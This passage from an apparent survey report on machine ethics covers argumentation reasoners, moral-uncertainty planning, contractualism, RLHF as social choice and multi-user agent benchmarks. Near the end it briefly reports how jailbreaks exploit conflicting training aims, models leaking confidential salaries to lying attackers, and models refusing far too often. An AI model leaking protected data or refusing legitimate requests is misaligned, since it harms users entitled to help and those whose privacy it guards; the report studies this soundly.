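| Collect data without permission | The manufacturer's | Obey the law; protect privacy |

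The program goes through up to four steps and stops when no conflict between duties remains:

1. It considers each stakeholder separately. The household's duty to protect privacy defeats its duty to report, so the household recommends privacy. The law recommends obeying the law and the manufacturer recommends collecting data, so they all conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together. This leaves two preferred extensions, one that collects data and reports the danger, and one that protects privacy.
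3. It pools the norms, so that one argument can draw on several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about registration in Norway now combines with a legal norm that businesses there must comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection law. The new argument makes matters worse, because there are now three preferred extensions.
4. It ranks the stakeholders using rules that depend on the situation. Here the law outranks the manufacturer because the device collects data, and it outranks the household because there is a danger. Under these priorities, one position remains: obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the danger.

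Pooling the norms works better in a variant of the example. If the law permits a business not to protect privacy, that permission defeats both the household's privacy duty and the manufacturer's duty to collect data. The speaker then complies with the law and reports the danger, and nobody has to rank the stakeholders.

In the second step, the duty to obey the law is in neither of the two extensions, which is a problem for anyone who wants the law to bind. The designers specified that collecting data attacks obeying the law but not the reverse, so the law's argument cannot defend itself. Another ranking rule puts the household above the law when there is no danger. This is deliberate, since the paper rejects always putting legal considerations first. For a machine that must respect hard ethics, I think it would be better to remove the illegal options first and use the program to argue about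 the rest.

The program's main advantage over a vote is that it can explain its decisions by showing which argument it accepted, which objections that argument faced and what defeated them. A family that disagrees can then challenge a particular premise, such as the claim that there was a danger.

### When moral theories disagree

People can also disagree because they hold different moral theories. One person may judge actions by how many lives they save, while another thinks theft is wrong whatever the consequences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the Markov decision process, a model for planning actions step by step, to cover several theories at once. The resulting multi-moral Markov decision process records what matters under each theory separately, either as a number or as whether the plan breaks a rule. The stakeholders rank the theories,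 and ties are allowed.

In their example, the Lost Insulin, Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simple version, new insulin arrives in two hours and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

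If each death counts as −10, the expected total is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Stealing is therefore better under a theory that counts lives, while waiting is better under a theory that forbids theft, and the higher-ranked theory determines the choice.

If the theories have equal rank, the planner uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of judging a decision in hindsight from every possible outcome. An outcome counts against a plan under a theory if another plan could have turned out better by that theory's standard and was also expected to do better. Bad luck after a sensible decision therefore doesn't count against the plan. For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against it under each theory. The paper calls this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest total.

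Suppose Hal compares only stealing now with waiting for the delivery. Waiting kills him 84% of the time, and each of those deaths is objectionable under the theory that counts lives, so waiting scores 0.84. Every outcome of stealing is objectionable under the theory that forbids theft, so stealing scores 1. Hal waits because waiting has the lower score.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a larger version of the Hal and Carla case, with ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be caught and can leave money for Carla. They used one theory that counts only Hal's welfare, one that counts only Carla's, and two rules about theft.

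| Theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and "no theft without compensation" equal, Carla below | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

A plan can score zero even when someone has a complaint. When Carla ranks first, Hal waits with almost no chance of survival, but the ranking blocks any objection made on his behalf. Adding a ban on theft at equal rank raised the score without changing the plan, so a legal prohibition needs to rank above the other theories or sit outside the ranking. Kolker and colleagues say that compensation partly brought the score back down, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare lower, so compensation may not explain the whole improvement.

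### Adding up moral value

A well-known alternative is to maximise expected moral value. A person decides how likely each theory is to be right, multiplies that probability by the value the theory gives an action, and adds up the results:

> EV(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *V*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that theory *i* is right and *V*ᵢ(*a*) is the value it gives to action *a*. Suppose Hal is 80% confident in the theory that counts lives and 20% confident in the one that forbids theft, which gives a theft the value −*v*. Stealing then scores 0.8 × (−5) − 0.2*v*, and waiting scores 0.8 × (−8.4) = −6.72. Hal should steal if *v* is below 13.6 and wait if it is above.

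Neither theory specifies *v*. The theory that forbids theft has no exchange rate between thefts and deaths, and the theory that counts lives gives theft no value of its own. The theories may therefore have no common scale, just as two people's scores may not be comparable. An infinite *v* would represent an absolute ban, but then even a 1% chance that the ban is right would settle the choice, however many lives were at stake.

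One reply is to rescale the theories so that each has the same gap between its best and worst options. With only two options, this means following whichever theory Hal thinks more likely. With more options, the answer can depend on which ones are on the list, because adding a terrible option widens the gap.

Kolker and colleagues' ranking of theories doesn't need an exchange rate, but it allows no trade-offs, just like a strict ranking of legal rights. Their method for equally ranked theories ignores the size of a loss, so an objection about a death counts no more than an equally likely objection about a small inconvenience. They also describe work by Ecoffet and Lehman in which theories vote with a limited budget. Each of these methods requires somebody to supply the ranks or probabilities.

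### Who ranks the reasons?

Even an agreed ranking of values may not settle a case. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), which presents an earlier version of Jiminy, describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. Two positions remain after the debate. One is to call the police, which serves legality and health. The other is to tell the parents but not the police, which serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, consumers' interests and health. The designers rank legality first and health last.

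They then need a rule for comparing sets of values. Under one rule, a set wins if it can match each of the other set's values with one at least as important, so the position that includes legality wins and the home calls the police. Another rule requires only that every value in a set be at least as important as the least important value in the other set. Health is the least important value in both sets, so both positions pass and they tie. The family would have to know which rule was used to understand why the police came.

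Liao and colleagues assume the ranking of values is given. They expect certification authorities to supply it for critical systems and say users could choose it for devices that can do little harm. They also suggest adding a layer of argument about the ranking itself, but that debate could end in a tie too.

Dargasz proposes letting a robot learn its priorities from corrections. In her bridge example, the robot might deliver its parcel while somebody drowns. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this reason to its rules. It can learn which duty comes first in the same way. People may well find it easier to judge a case than to rank principles in the abstract. But a group of judges can disagree, so it would still need a decision rule. Her experiments also used a simple program as the judge rather than people.

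I think the best reply is that examining reasons leaves less to rank. The debate about A, B and C needed no ranking, because C was a fact that answered B. Adding D left only one comparison, between bird data and the village's privacy. Somebody still has to make that comparison, but residents can understand and dispute it more easily than a table of numerical weights.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

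Contractualism is a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on agreement. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply his test, one compares the strongest complaint any person has against a principle with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. Small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a serious burden on one person.

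In the drone example, replacing W with X gives the residents 3 more points and the operator 3 fewer, so the scores alone don't settle whose complaint is stronger. Scanlon's test depends on what the points represent. If the residents lose sleep under W and the operator loses only some revenue under X, the residents can reasonably reject a principle that permits W. Replacing X with Y gives the residents just 1 more point and the conservation agency 2 fewer, so the residents have a weaker case for that change. On these assumptions, the test favours X.

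Critics object that the result of Scanlon's test depends mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted, and people who disagree about privacy will also disagree about which complaints are reasonable. The test still requires them to explain their complaints to each other, which a score does not.

Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society (Google DeepMind, 2023). Someone who does not know whether they will be a resident or the drone's operator has no reason to favour either.

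But the veil doesn't determine a principle by itself. Harsanyi argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the highest average, which would be W in the drone example. Rawls thought people should guard against the worst position, which would favour Y.

### Experiments behind the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues report five studies in which 2,508 participants picked a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game. Some chose without knowing whether they would be among the better-off or worse-off players. They most often wanted the assistant to help the worst-off player instead of maximising the total harvest. After learning their position, they were also more likely to keep their choice when they had a selfish reason to change it.

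These results support the idea that the veil reduces self-interest. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports a similar effect in decisions about scarce medical resources. But a harvesting game is much simpler than a dispute about a drone. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that the results might change with other uses of AI or in other cultures. They said in the magazine Nautilus that experiments like theirs can't by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that democratic methods are also necessary.

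Unlike the players in the game, the drone's stakeholders differ in their values as well as their luck. A conservationist who doesn't know whether she will live in the village still knows that she cares about birds. Rawls's full veil would hide her values too, but she can't forget them for the exercise. The veil is therefore likely to work better on disputes about who bears a burden than on disputes about what matters.

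### Approximating an agreement

Getting everyone to agree on principles takes time, and a machine often has to act at once. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should approximate the agreement people would reach, using only as much effort as the case deserves. For a new and important question, it could ask the people concerned to negotiate. It could also simulate their negotiation, work out what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or, with the least effort, apply a rule stored from an earlier agreement.

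The ideal agreement in their version is one from which everybody benefits, which is closer to Nash's bargaining than to Scanlon's test. They suggest choosing the method *m* that maximises

> E[ Πᵢ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − C(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain over no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. E is the expected value, since the system is unsure what people want.

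Subtracting a penalty for deliberation makes the choice depend on the scale of the residents' scores, a problem that the Nash product had avoided. Suppose a stored rule is to fly W, which has a product of 81, and a simulated negotiation would find X, which has a product of 168. If the simulation carries a penalty of 100 and the rule carries none, the rule scores higher, by 81 to 68. If the residents then multiply their scores by 4, the products become 324 and 672, and the simulation scores higher, by 572 to 324, even though the residents' preferences haven't changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible version, and a practical system could instead base the choice on how unusual the case is and how much harm a mistake would do.

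They tested that simpler approach on language models, using 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In the easy cases, following a common rule gave the right answer. In the hard ones, everyone would benefit if the AI broke the rule, for instance by opening a protected file that belonged to a colleague it could not contact. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got the hard cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between these methods did well with a moderate amount of computation, and the improvement was clearest in the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

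The researchers wrote the correct answers according to their own contractualist standard, so the test shows that prompts can change how much effort a model uses to reach those answers. It doesn't show that the colleague would be happy about the file. Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, and the same objection applies to a machine that acts on hypothetical consent.

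Levine and colleagues also imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where every affected neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. They think this agreement would justify an exception. Real consent is much better than simulated consent, but if the ordinance doesn't allow such exceptions, the town should amend the ordinance. A machine that makes exceptions whenever it thinks everyone agrees is no longer guaranteed to obey the law.

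### Reasoning before the deadline

Full moral reasoning can be slow even for a computer. A program that checked every possible set of arguments would check about a thousand sets for 10 arguments and over a billion for 30. Better algorithms avoid much of this work, but finding preferred extensions can still take a very long time in bad cases. Grounded extensions are quick to compute, but *The Jiminy Advisor* points out that they often contain no recommendation.

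Kolker and colleagues' planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for the Lost Insulin case, which had only 286 combinations of situation and time. They expect time and memory use to grow exponentially, because each plan can lead to a huge number of histories. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest that looking only a few steps ahead or sampling some of the histories might help.

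Designers could do the reasoning in advance and store the conclusions, so that two robots at a lift could apply a stored rule within their few seconds. *The Jiminy Advisor*, in a shorter summary, gives two reasons for still needing the program if designers can identify the difficult situations beforehand. Stakeholders may change during the machine's lifetime, and the program keeps track of who supported which decision.

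A drone's operator could combine these approaches. The program could reconsider the arguments overnight whenever a stakeholder or an important fact changed, and the drone would follow the stored conclusion during the day. The program should store the reasons as well as the conclusion. For example, the drone may fly W in July because the nests are empty. If the program stores only "fly W", the drone will still fly W the following April and scare birds off their eggs.

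## How do language-model assistants balance many people's values against fixed limits?

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn how to answer from examples and from people's ratings, so their developers usually have no decision rule to publish, whereas a drone operator can publish the rule that picked a flight plan. The raters disagree, and training settles their disagreements, often without anyone having decided how it should.

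### One reward for everyone

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits these choices. They then adjust the assistant to write answers with higher scores, while keeping it fairly close to the way it wrote before. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual formula linking the scores to the choices:

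> P(*y* beats *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))</sup>)

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, and P is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers *y* to *y′*. P is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when the reward for *y* is higher by 1. This is the same Bradley-Terry model that the kidney researchers used, but they fitted it to one person at a time, while RLHF fits a single set of rewards to everybody.

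*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of the chatbot company's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The scores below are invented.

| | Share of users | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
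|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off students | 80% | 5 | 6 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 6 | 4.8 |

If all the students pick the answer they score higher, the answer without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore gives that answer a reward ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the answer with the grant, even though the answer with the grant has the higher average score. Suppose instead that the low-income students cared as little as everyone else, and scored the answer with the grant 6 and the other 5. The comparisons and rewards would be exactly the same, because the comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how strongly.

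The last step of training can make this worse. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e<sup>*k* × gap</sup>, where *k* is the developer's setting for how hard to push towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot mentioned the grant in half its answers before this step. Afterwards, it would mention the grant in 20% of its answers if *k* were 1, and in about 1.5% if *k* were 3.

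### A hidden Borda count

When there are more than two possible answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule under which an illegal flight plan can change which lawful one wins. An answer's Borda score here is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. The proof relies on the fact that when the rewards fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

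The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. But developers seldom chose it on purpose, and it has a weakness that matters for language models. Adding a reworded copy of one answer can change which answer ranks first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A has the higher Borda score. Then add a reworded copy of B that everybody finds slightly less clear than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 40% against A and 100% against its own copy, an average of 70%. B moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

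Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to each answer in a large group of similar ones. The developer must then decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies. People may disagree about that too, for example about whether "the law forbids it" and "you shouldn't do it" are the same answer.

The proof also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, because training gives more weight to fitting all the other comparisons. Some developers also replace each split among the raters with the majority's choice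 before training. In theory, this turns the Borda count into a ranking by the number of rivals an answer beats, which ignores the size of each majority as well as how strongly raters feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate or lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove that reason. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but few people would want an assistant trained that way.

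### How much a divided population can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the best average score any assistant could achieve by the trained assistant's average score. They call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. In the Pell Grant example, the ratio is 6 / 4.8 = 1.25 if the chatbot always leaves the grant out.

How bad it can get depends on a number, β, for how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Put everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 5, a person who gives one answer 0.6 and another 0.4 picks the better one 73% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

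> (β / 2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In the worst case, then, people get only about 40% of the average satisfaction they could have had. Strangely, the guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. If people waver when two answers are close and don't waver when one is far better, their wavering carries information about how strongly they feel. People who always pick their favourite give no such clue.

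RLHF's distortion can be about twice this limit when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β once developers also require the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback (unrelated to the Nash product), reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, so it can handle cases where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But when one answer beats every other, it gives that answer every time unless it has to stay close to the original model. It would therefore leave out the Pell Grant too, so even the method with the best guarantee for the average can fail a fifth of the users.

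These are worst cases over hypothetical populations, not measurements of any assistant in use. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the answers people rated and the answers the model gave before training, and analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards.

An easier improvement may be to ask each person for more than one comparison. With only one, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild conditions, and the time people take to answer can also help.

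### Different answers for different people

Better methods of combining people's preferences still produce one answer for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three kinds of assistant that avoid this. The first presents the range of reasonable views. The second adopts the values of the person or group it serves. The third expresses each view roughly in proportion to the share of the population that holds it.

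Presenting several views suits questions about politics or religion, where users can read the answer and make up their own minds. It doesn't help when the assistant has to act, because the drone can fly only one of W, X and Y, however fairly the assistant describes all three.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the steering approach. Their program keeps a separate mix of answers for each group of users. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all the groups that user belongs to, has the user compare two answers, and updates each of those mixes. The main experiment used real ratings of four coffees from 3,369 tasters in six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per taster from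 the ratings, trained the program on most of the tasters and measured how much the rest would have liked the coffees chosen for them.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Steered to groups | 1.08 |
| Coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| Steering program with only one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Training on the whole population raised its average satisfaction but served the worst-off group less well than handing out coffee at random did. In a second experiment, a language model playing different characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Steering again did better than Nash learning, scoring 1.07 against 1.36, where lower is better. Random choice did worst this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

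Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by using set-aside data to find people whose tastes differed from the average, so other groups might gain less. A minority that nobody has named gets no protection of its own. The assistant also needs data on who belongs to which group, and a low-income student may not want to tell a chatbot about her family's finances. The biggest limitation is that one taster's coffee doesn't affect another's, whereas a resident and an operator share the same sky even if each has a perfectly steered assistant.

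Where people need a common answer, developers can learn a separate reward for each group and then train the assistant by the worst-off rule, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does (Chakraborty et al., 2024). This approach would restore the Pell Grant, since the lower score is 5 with the grant and 0 without it. But it requires comparing scores across groups.

### Principles and statements that groups write

Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on how an AI system should behave. The researchers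 turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles. This list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and the researchers trained one model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a test about social stereotypes.

This is good evidence that a company can train a capable model on principles it didn't write. It is weaker evidence about how to handle disagreement, because the researchers left out statements that divided the two main groups of voters. The method finds values people share, but the difficult cases for a drone or a hospital robot are those where people disagree. The public also had no say in the rest of the design. Bachmann and colleagues think people should also have a say in earlier choices, including which data a developer collects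 and whether it should build the system at all.

The "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tackles disagreement more directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might speak for the whole group.
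3. A reward model trained to make personal predictions estimates how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the machine uses their criticisms to write new ones.

The reward model here predicts each member's ranking separately, which preserves their disagreements until the vote. In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position.

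A preference of 56% is modest, and people may like a statement because it is vague. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that wrongly believes the drone films bedrooms could get a well-written statement that repeats the error. Agreeing on a statement doesn't commit anyone to a decision, either. Still, these participants read and judged the results, which makes this evidence stronger than most tests of ethical negotiation between machines.

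In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider whether such machines could help large numbers of people deliberate seriously and on equal terms, which citizens' assemblies can do only on a small scale. In related work, *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues used a language model to summarise opinions on abortion policy in five statements rather than one, chosen so that sizeable groups would each have a statement that represented them. In a trial with 100 US residents, 84 felt very well represented. For a lasting moral conflict, five honest statements are probably more useful than one that nobody fully believes, though somebody still has to decide the policy.

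### What the companies fix in advance

Besides ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic each use in training a long document they have published about how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's is the *Model Spec*, described here in its December 2025 version, and Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. Both distinguish between the company, the businesses that build products on its models (OpenAI calls them developers and Anthropic calls them operators), and the users of those products.

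| | *Model Spec* | *Claude's Constitution* |
|---|---|---|
| What no user may change | "Root" rules, which include bans on helping with terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or child sexual abuse | Seven "hard constraints", which include bans on helping with mass-casualty weapons or producing child sexual abuse material |
| Operators and users | Operators' instructions outrank users' | Operators get more trust, but may not turn Claude against its users |
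| Third parties | Quoted text and documents carry no authority; the assistant should protect other people's privacy | Their instructions count only as information; Claude should treat them honestly and considerately |
| Users who disagree | A later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank | Operators may give users authority over different matters |

OpenAI puts compliance with applicable law among the rules that no operator or user can change, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the rule of law together with privacy, autonomy and other values. Anthropic's seven fixed constraints cover only a few extreme harms, though it also forbids operators to use Claude for clearly illegal acts against users, such as unlawful discrimination. Neither company's fixed limits amount to hard ethics in this report's sense. A hospital or a drone operator that relied on them would still have to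 add the rules of its own field.

Anthropic points out that Claude can always obey all seven constraints at once, because it can always refuse. This avoids the conflicts between rules that care robots and cars face. Refusal works for an assistant that writes text, but a drone in mid-air will come down somewhere even if it rejects every flight plan.

Neither document gives much guidance on disagreements between users. OpenAI's rule that later instructions override earlier ones suits one person who changes her mind. If two people typed into the same conversation and the assistant treated them as one user, it would follow whoever typed last. Anthropic's approach allows users to have authority over different areas, as in an office where one person is in charge of the design and another of the budget. This is more useful, but it depends on an operator having assigned the roles.

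Ranking people by role determines who may give orders but doesn't show whose ethical view is better. For example, a housing association might use an assistant to plan survey flights. The manager, as operator, wants the camera on over the gardens, and a resident using the assistant wants it off. If both options are lawful, the ranking gives the manager priority, and would still do so if the two swapped opinions. Anthropic also asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept, which is closer to contractualism than to a chain of command. This leaves much to the model's judgment of what is reasonable.

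### Several users in one conversation

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. In one test, the model receives requests from simulated office staff, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. For example, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to decide which instructions to follow and then carry them out.

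The best models were good at picking the right instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing instructions. But conflict still made them worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

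The models also had to arrange meetings. GLM-5.3 did best and still failed in about a fifth of cases, either finding no time or choosing one that didn't suit everyone. When Yang and colleagues gave four models the same calendars but had a single organiser speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. The models seem to have found it harder to keep track of who had told them what than to do the scheduling itself.

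Another variation gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, such as an intern who owned the task. Three of the four models followed the stated authority as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 points less accurate, which suggests that its answers partly favored senior people. In a hospital, the same bias could lead an assistant to follow a consultant's preference on a decision that belongs to the patient.

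All the people in these tests were simulated, and using a weaker model to play them lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. The authority levels also determined the correct answer in the first test, so a high score shows that a model can apply a ranking but not that it can find a fair compromise between equals. Yang and colleagues leave that problem to future work and stress that their ranking is "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation".

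Models also may not represent disagreement well when nobody ranks the users for them. The older models that Dickerson and colleagues tested tended to side with the majority on kidney patients, and they sometimes got the majority's preference wrong. When two patients differed only in how many people depended on them, most humans chose the one with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer.

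### Trained limits and outside checks

A limit that a model learns in training is a strong tendency, so the model will usually respect it but may break it under pressure. This is partly because developers often combine ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness into a single reward. The reward model then trades one aim against the other, much as a penalty for illegal flights trades law against popularity. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe earlier research showing that many "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its rules, work by setting these two aims against each other. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the aims conflict, and the system can then choose the cautious answer. In their tests, this made the reward model much less likely to favour rule-breaking answers, but the range is still an estimate,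 so it can't guarantee that the limit will hold.

Yang and colleagues measured how well models keep to such limits over a conversation. Each model guarded confidential information, such as salaries, while authorised and unauthorised people asked about it, some of them lying about who they were. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping people entitled to an answer.

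GPT-5.2, an older model, leaked nothing in 216 conversations that included legitimate users. When the researchers removed those users and kept the same attackers, it leaked protected details in 32% of conversations. A company that had run only the first test might have wrongly concluded that the limit always held.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in 13 models that acted for one person while dealing with others. Some refused far too often. Better prompts and extra training reduced leaks but increased excessive refusals.

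An outside check can avoid this trade-off where the limit is precise. If separate software confirms a person's identity before fetching the salary file, the model never receives the figures in a conversation with someone who shouldn't have them, so no prompt can extract them. The model can then be as helpful as possible with the information it does have. Yang and colleagues recommend such checks over instructions in the prompt. As with a shield or a runtime enforcer, the protection is only as reliable as the rule and the identity records it uses.

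Outside filters may help some models and hinder others. In a further test, Yang and colleagues used a perfect filter to delete every request from lower-ranking users before the model saw it. GPT-4o-mini became 15.3 points more accurate at carrying out the remaining instructions, while Qwen3-30B became 5.2 points less accurate, though that drop could be chance. The researchers suggest that the deleted requests sometimes contained context the model needed. Giving the models a written list of who had what authority also had mixed effects, raising Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

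Many limits are also too vague for a filter to enforce. Software can check whether a route crosses restricted airspace, but not whether a reply to a worried resident is manipulative. To guard against manipulation, the operator has to rely on the model's training and on people who read samples of its answers. If the housing association lets its assistant propose flight plans, a separate program should check each plan against the airspace map before the drone takes off, and the assistant should not be able to switch that program off.

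## Who should set the ethical preferences, and how can those affected challenge the result?

Someone has to choose a decision rule's weights, its fallback and the people whose scores it counts, and that choice often determines the result. The user, the company that makes or operates the machine, or a public body could make it. Researchers have argued most thoroughly about who should choose for self-driving cars, mostly in a rare emergency where the car can't avoid killing someone and can only affect who dies.

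### Letting the passenger decide

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose giving the passenger of a self-driving car a dial that sets how the car weighs its passengers' lives against other people's. At the "altruist" end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and at the "egoist" end it always saves its passengers. The "impartial" setting in the middle gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths. If the passenger is not in danger, the dial has no effect and the car takes the path with the fewest deaths.

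Their best argument comes from criminal law. The defence of necessity may excuse a driver who kills a pedestrian because swerving would have killed the driver. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier was never in danger, so the defence probably doesn't cover the programmer, especially if the car kills several people to save one. With a dial, the person who makes the choice is again the person whose life is at risk. But I doubt the two cases are similar enough. One reason to excuse the driver is that few people who are about to die can think of strangers, whereas the passenger sets the dial calmly before the journey.

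Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. It gives the passenger's life a weight *w* and the other person's life a weight 1 − *w*. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*, the car swerves when

> *w* × *p* < (1 − *w*) × *q*

Suppose a self-driving car gives its passenger's risk of death a weight *w* of 0.6 and a pedestrian's a weight of 0.4. Swerving gives the passenger a risk *p* of 0.5, and going straight gives the pedestrian a risk *q* of 0.9. The car compares the weighted risks, 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the pedestrian, and swerves. If *q* is 0.7, the pedestrian's weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would swerve. With *w* at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger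 a 10% risk of death.

Contissa and colleagues doubt that such behaviour would be legal. They want regulators or courts to limit how selfish a passenger's setting may be, and they would hold the maker liable if the dial went past that limit. For example, if the law forbade an action certain to kill a pedestrian when the risk to the passenger was below 50%, the dial would have to stop at two thirds. They also expect insurers to charge egoists more, which would let richer passengers pay to protect themselves by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

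### Making one setting compulsory

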